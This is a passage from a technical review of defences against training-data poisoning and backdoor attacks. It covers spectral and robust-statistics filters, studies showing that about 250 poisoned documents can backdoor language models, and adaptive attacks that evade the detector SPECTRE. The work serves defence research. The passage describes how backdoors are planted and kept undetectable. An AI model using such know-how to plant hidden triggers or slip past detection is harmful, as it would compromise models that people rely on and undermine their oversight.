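With a small trusted sample, the defender doesn't have to assume a particular tail for the distribution of clean scores. If 100 examples are known to be clean, the defender can use their highest score as the cut-off. On average, one in 101 new clean examples, or about 1%, will exceed it. If 6% of a label's examples exceed the cut-off, roughly 5% are probably poisoned. This estimate is imprecise, because in one trusted sample out of 20, the cut-off is so low that about 3% or more of clean examples exceed it. The trusted images must also resemble the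 clean training images, and a mismatch may explain the high false positive rates of Lin and colleagues' detector.

Hayase and colleagues do not assume that the defender has any trusted data, which rules out several earlier defences. Checking a random sample by hand may not produce trusted data. If 5% of the examples with a given label are poisoned, a random sample of 100 of them will include at least one poisoned example more than 99% of the time. Label-consistent attacks use images that look correctly labelled, so a person checking by hand could miss them, and one such image in the trusted sample could raise the cut-off far above the clean scores.

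### A test of wrong rates

Anderson and Phillips measured how assuming the wrong corruption rate affects mean estimation. They fixed the true rate at 20% and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46%, in four settings with different clean data and noise. Most estimators performed almost equally well whichever rate was assumed.

In each round, the QUE filter deletes a share of the points equal to half the assumed poison rate, and it stops once the variance is low enough. This stopping rule does not depend on the assumed rate, and it determines how many points are deleted in total. With 500 points, an assumed rate of 1% means about two or three deletions per round over many rounds, while 40% means about 100 deletions in a single round.

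The version used for real data also stops after deleting twice the assumed share of bad points. At an assumed rate of 1%, it can delete only about ten of the 100 bad points. Its accuracy fell when the assumed rate was too low, but overestimates did no harm.

In two simpler methods, the assumed rate directly sets the total share of points deleted. In two of the four settings, their error grew with the assumed rate and eventually exceeded that of the plain average. On uncorrupted data, the filters still matched the average at high assumed rates, but these two methods did much worse. SPECTRE's final step is of this type, since it deletes a fixed number of examples. The experiment measured only the error of the mean, so it does not show how many bad points each method left in the data.

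### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The filters' guarantees are stated in terms of a poison rate, but an adversary may need a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain fraction of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, including some with half or double the usual amount of text.

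The backdoor attack succeeds if the model produces gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, which Souly and colleagues added to a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. These are simple backdoors, and they did not test whether those planted in pretraining survive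 realistic safety training.

For spectral detection, a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harder to find as the data set grows. With m poisoned examples among n, the rate is m/n, and the separability condition of Tran and colleagues, |Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε, becomes

|Δ| ≥ σ√(6n/m).

The required distance grows with the square root of the data set's size. If we treat shares of tokens as shares of documents, the distance is about 410σ for the smallest model and 1,900σ for the largest.

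That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and whitening can lower the requirement. After whitening, the poison adds about m|δ|²/n to the variance along the shift. If the clean covariance is known exactly and the data are normal in d dimensions, this increase must exceed sampling noise of order √(d/n), so |δ| must be at least of order (dn)^(1/4)/√m. A 22-fold increase in data, as between these two models, then raises the required distance by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 4.7.

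If the covariance estimate has an error η that does not shrink with more data, |δ| must exceed about √(ηn/m), so the threshold again grows with the square root of n. With a 1% error, the threshold is 17 standard deviations for the smallest model and 79 for the largest. The theorem of Wang and colleagues guarantees detection at much smaller distances, but it requires on the order of d²/ε³ examples. For a fixed m, this equals d²n³/m³, which grows faster than n, so adding clean data makes the requirement harder to meet.

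Overestimating the rate is less of a problem at this scale, because deleting 0.1% of a large text collection probably does little harm. If the defender knew the right direction, deleting the most extreme 0.1% of documents along it would remove all but about one of 250 poisoned documents that are normally distributed and centred six standard deviations out. But in the largest model's training data, those 250 documents would raise the variance along that direction by only 0.00006, so the top eigenvector is unlikely to reveal it.

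Dividing the collection into groups of similar documents would raise the poison rate within one group if most of the poisoned documents fell into it. For example, 250 poisoned documents in a group of 10,000 would make up 2.5% of it, which is within the range of SPECTRE's tests. However, pretraining text has no labels to define such groups. Souly and colleagues did not test any filter on their poisoned data.

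## Whether network representations fit the statistical assumptions

The guarantees for robust estimators hold only if the clean data meet certain conditions, and most of the calculations so far assumed normally distributed points. Representations measured in trained networks are often not normally distributed. The mean filters can tolerate much of this departure, but the covariance filter that SPECTRE uses for whitening is more sensitive to it.

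### What each method assumes

| Method | Assumption about clean representations | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mean filter | The variance in every direction is below a known bound | Clean points alone trigger the filter, and it keeps deleting them |
| More accurate mean filter | The covariance is the identity after whitening, and the tails are sub-Gaussian | The filter deletes clean points in the tails, and the smaller error bound no longer holds |
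| Covariance filter | The fourth moments are those of a normal distribution | The filter deletes clean points and underestimates the variance where tails are heavy |
| All of them | The points are independent draws from one distribution | The sample contains less information than its size suggests |

Near-duplicates violate the assumption that samples are independent. If 5,000 images consist of 500 photographs in ten almost identical copies each, estimates from them have about as much sampling noise as estimates from 500 independent images.

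### Single activations

Many networks set negative activations to zero, so their activations cannot be exactly normal. If an activation would otherwise be standard normal, its fourth moment after standardising is 5.4 instead of 3. The covariance filter takes differences between pairs of points when the mean is unknown, which halves the excess over 3 and brings the fourth moment down to 4.2. The filter's measure of corruption is then 1.6 on clean data, compared with 1 for normal data. When set for 5% poison, with all constants equal to 1, the filter starts deleting points at about 1.53, so it would delete points from this clean data.

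In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) fitted five standard distributions to the activations of three image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19) on four data sets, including CIFAR-10. After the first layer, the normal distribution fitted very poorly. The gamma and Weibull distributions, which have one-sided tails, fitted best. Chapman and Farvardin also report that the tails lengthen with depth, except on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they shorten abruptly in the last layer. This finding is less certain because the parameter they use for tail length only sets the scale in the Weibull formula they print.

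In other tests, late-layer activations were also not normally distributed. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) tested the 2,048 features of the Inception-v3 image classifier, and every one failed a normality test at the 1% level. SPECTRE works with combinations of many activations, which tend to be closer to normal than single ones. But when *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) projected Inception features onto random directions, the projections were still not normal. Features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, were closer to normal.

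*Igeood* (2022) tested whether each coordinate of a DenseNet image classifier's representations, taken separately, was normally distributed within each class. The Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is 1 for a perfect fit to a normal distribution, was close to 1 in every layer except the penultimate one. This exception matters because filters for poisoned data usually work on late layers.

With thousands of points, even a small deviation from normality is statistically significant, so a failed test does not mean that the deviation is large. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tested whether a network's output for the correct digit was normally distributed, using 5,000 MNIST images per class. The test rejected normality for all ten classes, although W ranged from 0.983 to 0.998.

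A high W does not guarantee that the covariance filter will work, either. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one and has a W of about 0.99 in large samples, but its fourth moment is 4.2. The covariance filter depends on that moment, so a defender should measure it directly.

### Whole representations

A vector's coordinates can each look normally distributed even when their joint distribution does not. Chapman and Farvardin found that pairs of features were nearly uncorrelated in their usual range but tended to take extreme values together. Whitening removes correlation but leaves this dependence, which makes some vectors much longer than others.

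*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) measured the lengths of whitened CLIP vectors in 512 dimensions. The lengths varied 8 to 9 times as much as they would for normally distributed data. Squared length is one of the quadratic functions that the covariance filter checks. Its variance is roughly 60 to 80 times the value for such data, or 30 to 40 times after pairing, so the filter would treat ordinary CLIP vectors as heavily corrupted. Images with the same label may vary less.

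More evidence comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. A common method measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean, assuming that all classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked these assumptions for the features just before the output layer in models trained on ImageNet. In two vision transformers, SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B16, the features had much heavier tails than a normal distribution. In SwinV2-B, the length of the feature vector also varied far more than expected, both within and between classes. The features of a third transformer, a ViT trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, were close to normal.

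Müller and Hein also measured how far each class's variance differs from the shared variance in a random direction. The average squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B16 and 0.05 for the ViT, or typical differences of 51%, 49% and 22%. With over a thousand images per class, sampling noise would contribute only about 0.002 to these averages. A defender who pools labels to get a larger sample would introduce errors as large as these typical differences into the covariance.

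*Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) studies images produced by generative adversarial networks. It shows that, in the limit of many samples and dimensions, the matrix of inner products between the images' representations behaves as if the data came from a mixture of normal distributions. Means and covariances are then enough to describe how many standard classifiers perform. This seems to support the filter's assumptions, but the result covers only generated images, and it does not imply that the fourth moments or the tails along a particular direction are normal, which the covariance filter needs.

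### Language models

Evidence for language models is mixed, and some of it concerns quantities other than those a filter uses. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) reports that the coordinates of BERT's vectors passed a normality test in several layers. The test's critical value, 0.032, is the usual 5% threshold for about 768 values, which is the number of coordinates in one BERT vector. The test therefore seems to examine how coordinates are distributed within a single vector, but filtering depends on how one coordinate, or one direction, varies across many inputs.

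*Semantic Volume* (2025) tested whether embeddings were jointly normal after reducing the number of dimensions. Squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-square distribution when the data are normal, so the paper compared the quantiles of the observed distances with chi-square quantiles and counted an R² above 0.8 as strong support for normality. In one data set, 90.5% of the query embeddings met this threshold, and in another, 71.4% of the response embeddings did. The threshold is lenient, because even exponential data, which are plainly skewed, reach an R² of about 0.82 when compared with normal quantiles in the same way.

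Language-model embeddings also vary much more in some directions than in others. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), earlier work found that word vectors share a large common mean and a few dominant directions, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. In a comparison of six recent models, this unevenness was about 60 times as large in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most uneven model. These measurements are for single-token vectors, not whole documents. If document representations are similarly uneven, an unwhitened spectral score would mostly measure word frequency.

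### Near-singular covariance and collapse

Whitening fails if the clean images with a given label have zero variance in some direction, for example because an activation is zero for all of them. Dropping such directions avoids the numerical problem but makes the filter miss any poison that appears only in them.

When a network continues training after it classifies all its training examples correctly, the representations under each label can shrink towards their mean, making many variances small at once. This process is called neural collapse. If the clean spread and the poisoned group's shift shrink by the same factor, the Mahalanobis distance between the groups stays the same. But the shift may shrink by more, because the network gives both groups the same label. Suppose the clean standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 while the shift falls from 6 to 0.2. The Mahalanobis distance then falls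 from 6 to 2, and the groups overlap. A defender could compare representations from several points in training to see whether this happens.

### SPECTRE's dimension sweep

The most direct evidence about poison filters comes from the attack with 500 label-consistent images, in which SPECTRE worked only with about 55 dimensions or fewer. Hayase and colleagues argue that it failed with more dimensions because clean representations have heavy tails in some of the lower-variance directions, and these tails distort the covariance estimate when the sample is small.

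The sweep does not separate the effect of heavy tails from that of sample size, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain the failure. In the attack with 31 two-pixel images, SPECTRE had about the same number of clean deer images and needed at least 85 dimensions, yet it still found most of the poison. The attacks also differed in the amount of poison and the training code, so heavy tails are not the only remaining explanation. A defender could test for the effect of tails by simulating normal data with the same covariance and sample size. If the filter works on the simulated data at 60 dimensions but fails on the real data, the shape of the distribution is causing the failure.

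### Representations that depend on the poison

Under ε-corruption, the clean points that the adversary does not replace stay unchanged. Network representations do not meet this condition, because the network that computes them was trained on the poisoned images. Changing one poisoned image changes the trained weights and can move every clean representation. The clean representations are also not independent, since the network was trained on all of the clean images together.

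This dependence can help the defender, because training amplifies the trigger. But the same mechanism gives the adversary some influence over the clean covariance, which the theorems treat as fixed.

The published statistics do not show how large this influence is. When Tran and colleagues added planes to the birds, the second and third singular values became 1,207 and 1,130, close to the first and second values for the birds alone (1,194 and 1,116). One would expect this if both measurements came from the same network and the planes added one new direction. Measuring the effect on the clean birds would require a second network trained without the planes.

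A defender could restore some independence by training the network on one half of the data and filtering the other half. If the adversary adds poison without seeing the clean sample, as in Huber's model, the clean representations in the second half are independent draws once the network is fixed, though the adversary can still influence their distribution by poisoning the first half. Under full ε-corruption, the adversary sees both halves, so this independence is lost. Using a network trained earlier on trusted data removes the dependence entirely, but nothing in that network's training would have led it to amplify the trigger.

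### Rare clean subgroups

Even if every assumption held, a filter could still delete rare clean groups along with the poison, as happened with the genetic data. Suppose 250 of 5,000 images labelled "deer" show deer in snow, and another 250 are poisoned. After whitening, each group is shifted by 6 in its own direction and otherwise varies like the remaining images. Each group raises the variance in its direction from 1 to 2.71, so the spectral and QUE scores don't distinguish between them.

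If the defender deletes the 375 highest-scoring images, about 188 come from each group. About 62 poisoned images remain, and in SPECTRE's tests, an attack with that many images and a single wave pattern succeeded 74.4% of the time. The filter also removes three quarters of the deer in snow. The usual accuracy test would hardly reveal this loss. If 5% of the deer in the CIFAR-10 test set stood in snow and the retrained network misclassified them all, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

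A rare subgroup under another label could also lead SPECTRE to filter the wrong label.

The covariance filter looks for high fourth moments, so large subgroups cause it less trouble than small ones. If a label splits evenly into two groups, each with its mean three within-group standard deviations from the overall mean, the standardised fourth moment along the line joining them is 1.4, well below the normal value of 3. For the 5% of deer in snow, it is 9.

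### A weaker condition on fourth moments

Robust covariance estimation does not strictly require normal data. A weaker condition is hypercontractivity, which limits the fourth moment in every direction v:

average of (v·(x − μ))⁴ ≤ C × (variance along v)².

For normal data, C is 3. The condition is certifiable if the difference between its two sides is a sum of squared polynomials, because an algorithm can then search for a proof by semidefinite programming. Polynomial-time estimators exist for such data but are far slower than the filters.

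The guarantee is weaker as well. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a share ε of the clean points contributes at most √(Cε) times the variance in any direction, which limits how much an adversary can lower the variance by deleting points. At ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.39 for C = 3 and 0.67 for C = 9, compared with 0.15 from the bound for normal data, ignoring constants. The earlier bound on how much poison a filter misses is useful only if the group means are more than about 2.8 standard deviations apart when the covariance error is 0.15, and more than 5 when it is 0.39.

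Hypercontractivity does not solve the problem of rare subgroups. If an activation is 1 for a share p of the clean images and 0 for the rest, C must be about 1/p. The limit √(Cε) is then about √(ε/p). This is above 1, which makes the limit useless, whenever the subgroup's share p is smaller than the share ε of points the adversary may control.

Heavy tails did little harm to mean estimation in simulations. Anderson and Phillips replaced the normal clean data with Laplace and Poisson data, and the best filters performed almost as well as on normal data. They also tried a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose fourth moment is infinite, and the filters' estimates were more accurate than the average of the clean points because deleting extreme clean points reduces noise. Covariance estimation does not benefit in the same way, because deleting extreme points lowers the estimated variance.

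### Making representations closer to normal

Müller and Hein propose dividing each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. The table shows how this affects the error rate for the three transformers. The error rate is the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary images, averaged over five test sets.

| Model | Variance mismatch, before | Variance mismatch, after | Error rate, before | Error rate, after |
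|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Across 44 models, the average error rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved. Before the change, images with short feature vectors tended to have small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they belonged to the training distribution. A filter could miss poisoned images with short vectors for the same reason.

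These tests used clean training data, so they do not show that the change helps against poison. Because the change gives every vector length one, vectors that point in roughly the same direction hardly vary along that direction, and whitening magnifies whatever skewed variation remains. In some language models, the change would make little difference. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that final-layer vectors already have nearly constant length, around 140 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

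Whether representations fit the statistical assumptions also depends on how the network was trained. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar representations to related inputs, such as two altered versions of one image, and different representations to unrelated ones. Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026) show in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* that a common form of this training pushes representations towards a normal distribution. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the coordinates of the representations were nearly normal after contrastive training but deviated substantially from normal after ordinary training with labels. A defender could filter contrastive representations, but the poison may stand out less in them because training without labels does not teach the network that the trigger predicts the target label.

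Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, add a layer that makes activations closer to normally distributed during ordinary training. They report better accuracy and more robustness to random noise, but this is not evidence of protection against a trigger chosen by an attacker.

### Checks a defender can run

Before relying on a covariance filter, a defender can compare the squared Mahalanobis distances with a chi-square distribution and test individual directions for normality. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) uses the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, and accepts a coordinate as normal if the statistic is below 0.752. This threshold corresponds to roughly the 5% level, so about five in 100 coordinates should fail even if the data are normal.

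Testing normality in all dimensions at once takes far more data than testing one dimension at a time. *QAEncoder* (2024) found that one such joint test, Henze–Zirkler, often rejected samples drawn from a 768-dimensional normal distribution when the samples were too small.

All these checks run on data that may contain poison, which can make a check fail. Comparing labels helps if the adversary has targeted only one. Heavy tails under all ten labels are probably a property of the network, whereas heavier tails under a single label could come from poison or from a rare clean subgroup. Someone then has to inspect the images to tell these two causes apart, and even that may not be enough in a label-consistent attack.

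## Whether a successful backdoor must leave a detectable trace

Spectral filters can work only if poisoned and clean examples with the same label have different representations. If an adversary could plant a working backdoor without creating such a difference, a better covariance estimate would not help. Most published attacks create one, but researchers have built successful attacks that SPECTRE almost entirely misses.

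### Why training tends to create a trace

Tran and colleagues attribute the trace to training, which amplifies a trigger that predicts the target label by itself. In their view, anyone who claims an attack is undetectable must show that training never produces such a trace.

Their results fit this argument. They report 18 attacks on the same architecture with 250 poisoned images each. In each of the 12 attacks that succeeded at least 95% of the time, their filter missed at most one poisoned image. In the other six, which succeeded less than 90% of the time, it missed between 1 and 57.

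This pattern does not hold everywhere. Hayase and colleagues' three-pixel attack, which used 500 poisoned images, was one of their most successful. The unwhitened filter hardly weakened it, yet SPECTRE found nearly all of the poison. The attack did leave a detectable trace, but the top eigenvector of the raw representations did not reveal it.

The argument also has a gap. For the backdoor to work, the network must move triggered planes away from ordinary planes and across the decision boundary, but a filter can detect triggered planes only if their representations differ from those of birds. If a network gave triggered planes and birds the same representation in some layer, the backdoor would work perfectly and leave no trace in that layer.

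Even without amplification by the network, a poisoned image of a plane with a grey pixel would still differ from a clean image of a bird. By the data-processing inequality, no layer of a fixed network can increase the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions. Amplification makes the existing difference detectable with simple statistics such as the variance.

### Attacks that suppress the separation

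In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two adaptive attacks that change only the training data and are meant to reduce the difference between clean and poisoned representations. They compared these with six established attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images under the target label and averaging three runs.

| Attack | Success without filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
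|---|---|---|---|
| Six established attacks | 89.0–99.9% | 96.4–100% | 0.8–7.7% |
| First adaptive attack | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Second adaptive attack | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

A backdoor can therefore succeed without the separation that SPECTRE needs. However, the adaptive attacks only reduced the difference between poisoned and clean images. Qi and colleagues still found a difference when they fit the best linear boundary between the two groups, but they did so by using knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a defender does not have.

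Suppressing the trace also weakened the first attack. It succeeded 89.0% of the time at the weakest setting, where SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison, but only 56.5% of the time at the strongest, where SPECTRE removed none. Both adaptive attacks became easier to detect when the number of poisoned images grew to about 1,000. According to Qi and colleagues, adversaries who control the training process can make the two groups indistinguishable, but it is an open question whether poisoning alone can do so.

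An earlier version of this paper, *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, reported that SPECTRE removed none of the poison in three of the established attacks. In the later version, SPECTRE removed at least 96% in each. It therefore probably failed earlier because of how it ran, for example because the wrong label was chosen, and not because the attacks left no trace.

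### Detection without assumptions

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector works against every possible poison. The detector sees the training set and has to decide whether an adversary has replaced some of the examples. It knows the clean distribution exactly, but not the distribution of the poisoned examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than a coin flip in at least one case, even when the total variation distance between the two distributions must be at least 0.99.

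Suppose, for example, that the clean data are uniform over a very large set of images, and the adversary draws the poison from a secret, randomly chosen 1% of that set. The distance between the two distributions is 0.99, but as long as no image appears twice, draws from the secret subset look exactly like draws from the whole set. There are about 10^7398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. For an error rate of 25%, the theorem requires a training set whose size has about 3,700 digits.

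However, the theorem does not require the poison to work. A secret random subset of images contains no pattern that a network could learn as a trigger. The result rules out a universal test for tampering, but a successful backdoor might still have to leave a trace. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific settings if the method makes explicit or implicit assumptions about the adversary.

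They also criticise most defence papers for not reporting false positive rates on clean data. Qi and colleagues did run SPECTRE on an unpoisoned training set. It deleted 1.5% of the images, and accuracy after retraining was 91.6%, compared with 92.0% without filtering.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network towards the label "cat". Some triggers work without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers has a similar effect for the label "deer" in CIFAR-10.

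Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They support this with examples rather than a formal theorem. The same difficulty makes it impossible to determine the poison rate from the data alone. A feature such as a hat may leave a strong trace in the representations without being evidence of an attack.

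### The strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one that they can tie to the success of the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any property that an example either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the network's average margin in favour of the given label, on examples with the feature that it has not trained on, when exactly k training examples have the feature. The strength of the feature at k is

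s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more such example. If there are p poisoned examples, the assumption is that at some chosen fraction of p, the trigger is stronger by a fixed amount than every other feature that p examples share.

The trigger has little effect before poisoning and a large effect afterwards, so g(p) is much larger than g(0). The gain per example must therefore be at least (g(p) − g(0))/p for some k. A natural feature could be just as strong, but then it would work just as well as a trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to treat the two differently.

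The gain may be large at some k but small at the k where the defender measures it. This happened in one of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, which poisoned 5% of the data. The researchers trained networks on random halves of the data, and half of the poison was enough for the full effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates ranked poisoned examples above clean ones with a ROCAUC of only 0.61. When the researchers used random 30% subsets instead, the ROCAUC rose to 0.99.

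To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks per attack on subsets of the training data. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's margin on that example from which other examples were in its training subset. Poisoned examples raise one another's margins, so the method searches for a group whose members have large weights on each other. They prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature and the formulas are accurate enough, the best group of size p is exactly the set of poisoned examples.

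The proof requires the formulas to be highly accurate. The trigger's lead in strength must exceed the product of 2pn^(1/4), the formulas' root-mean-square error and an unspecified constant, where p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the total number of training examples. For 750 poisoned examples among 50,000, 2pn^(1/4) is about 22,000. Finding the best group is also NP-hard, so the researchers use a local search that the proof does not cover.

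After filtering with the method and retraining, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% in all eight attacks. SPECTRE did worse in the six attacks for which the comparison includes it, where accuracy ranged from 20% to 81%. In the first attack, it raised accuracy only from 19.9% to 20.2%. That attack poisoned 750 images, or 1.5% of the training set. If they all received one label, they made up about 13% of the images with that label, more than the 9% in Hayase and colleagues' largest attacks. The higher rate may explain part of SPECTRE's failure, but the network was also different. The poison in this attack left a strong trace in how the training examples affected each other, even though filtering with SPECTRE's scores did not remove the backdoor.

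### Excess capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) determine when a learning problem allows a backdoor. They assume two labels and a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed class that includes the true labelling rule. The adversary adds triggered examples with the wrong label. The memorization capacity is the number of separate sets of inputs that the learner could label arbitrarily while still labelling clean data correctly with probability 1. They prove that a backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity, counting only sets of triggered inputs, is at least 1.

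The earlier example with a trigger coordinate has spare capacity because all clean inputs have a third coordinate of 0, so the classifier's weight on that coordinate can take any value. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a spare capacity of at least d − s if the clean data occupy only s of those dimensions. If the clean data fill a convex region of the whole space, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have no spare capacity, and no backdoor is possible. The number of poisoned examples that is enough to plant a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data, and Souly and colleagues later observed a similar pattern in language models.

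A set of inputs can have arbitrary labels in this sense only if clean data fall into it with probability zero. So in this framework, a working trigger always produces inputs that essentially never occur in clean data, and someone who knew the clean distribution exactly could recognise them. The hat trigger does not fit the framework, because hats also occur in clean photographs.

Manoj and Blum also give conditions under which a defender can detect poisoning. The defender must know the set of possible triggers, none of which may change an input's true label. The defender must also be able to minimise the robust loss, the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong under at least one of these triggers. With enough clean data, two outcomes are possible.

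- **The lowest achievable loss is well above zero.** The true labelling rule has zero robust loss on clean data, so the training set must contain poison, and the defender rejects it.
- **The lowest achievable loss is close to zero.** The classifier then labels nearly all clean examples correctly under every permitted trigger. This carries over to new inputs, so the backdoor fails.

The trace in this case is a contradiction between labels. A clean image of a plane must keep the label "plane" when the defender adds the grey pixel, but the poisoned examples label such images "bird". Label-consistent attacks create no such contradiction. In a test on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, as the theory predicts. It is still unclear how well this works for deep networks in general, because training can minimise their robust loss only approximately.

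Manoj and Blum prove that, under similar assumptions and if at most one sixth of the training set is poisoned, filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent. An algorithm that learns a classifier without a backdoor can be used to select a training subset clean enough for robust training, and vice versa.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

The best-known results on undetectable backdoors concern an adversary who builds the model, rather than one who only poisons its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from an outside company. The company could build the model so that a tiny change to a taxpayer's address makes it accept a fraudulent return, and then sell the method for finding that change.

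In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show that a successful backdoor can be undetectable to anyone who cannot break standard cryptography. One construction uses digital signatures and hides the backdoor from a defender who can only query the model. Another, for models built on random features, hides it even from a defender who can inspect the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no advantage over an attacker without the secret, and proposes stronger backdoors with statistical instead of computational secrecy.

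None of these results applies when the defender trains the network. The dishonest company controls the training and never has to hand over any poisoned examples. An adversary who can only add training examples has to rely on the defender's training algorithm to create the backdoor, and so has much less control over the weights.

### A model with an exact solution

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a trigger has to be for a given amount of poison. The data consist of two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. The adversary takes a fraction π of the source class, shifts these points by a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the target label. Poisoned points then make up a fraction π/(1 + π), or roughly π, of the points with the target label.

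Let S be half the distance between the class means and A the size of the shift, both measured in standard deviations within a class. A is proportional to α. After whitening, the trigger's direction is perpendicular to the line between the classes, so it has no effect on a clean model. The learner fits

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

by least squares and predicts the label from the sign of f. A linear learner has β = 0. The feature learner can also use the square of the projection on u, and Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

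1. The linear learner gives the trigger's direction a weight of order πA. A triggered input lies A further along this direction, so its output changes by order πA².
2. For the feature learner, the curvature β is of order πA². The squared projection of a triggered input is about A², so its output changes by order πA⁴.

When π is small, the attack success rate in both cases is

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · E/(E + 2)),

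where Φ is the normal distribution function. E is πA² for the linear learner and πA⁴/2 for the feature learner. Reducing the poison by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 100 times as strong against the linear learner, but only 10 times as strong against the feature learner. In neither case does the attack reduce clean accuracy by an amount proportional to π.

The model is highly simplified. When Seddik and Seddik trained u by gradient descent instead of fixing it, u responded to the trigger 60% to 95% as strongly as the best direction, which is enough for the squared feature to dominate at low poison rates. For the image data sets, they tested the formulas on points drawn from normal distributions fitted to the images, so these tests do not check the assumption of normality. The model also does not fully explain why a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can backdoor language models.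 In the model, an attack with a fixed trigger needs a constant fraction of poison, so the number of poisoned examples still grows with the data set.

### The trace in this model

Seddik and Seddik's formulas allow a comparison with whitened spectral filtering, but this comparison is an inference from their model, since they do not analyse detection.

If a defender whitens the inputs under the target label with the clean covariance, the trigger adds about πA² to the variance along its direction. The table gives this added variance for attacks that succeed 90% of the time when S is 1.5, which corresponds to a clean accuracy of 93% and makes E 6.3. The last column gives the variance that the poison adds to the squared projection (u·x)² when (u·x)² is scaled to have variance 1 on clean data. It ignores terms that vanish as π falls.

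| π | Linear learner: A | Linear learner: added variance in inputs | Feature learner: A | Feature learner: added variance in inputs | Feature learner: added variance in squared projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 0.04 | 6.3 |

Against a linear learner, πA² determines both the attack's success and the variance it adds, so the adversary cannot reduce the added variance without weakening the attack. Against the feature learner, the added variance in the inputs shrinks in proportion to √π. If the covariance estimate is off by 15%, that error exceeds the added variance once the poisoned fraction π falls below about 0.2%. The added variance in the squared projection does not depend on π, so a defender who relies on variance would have to look for the trace in the learned features.

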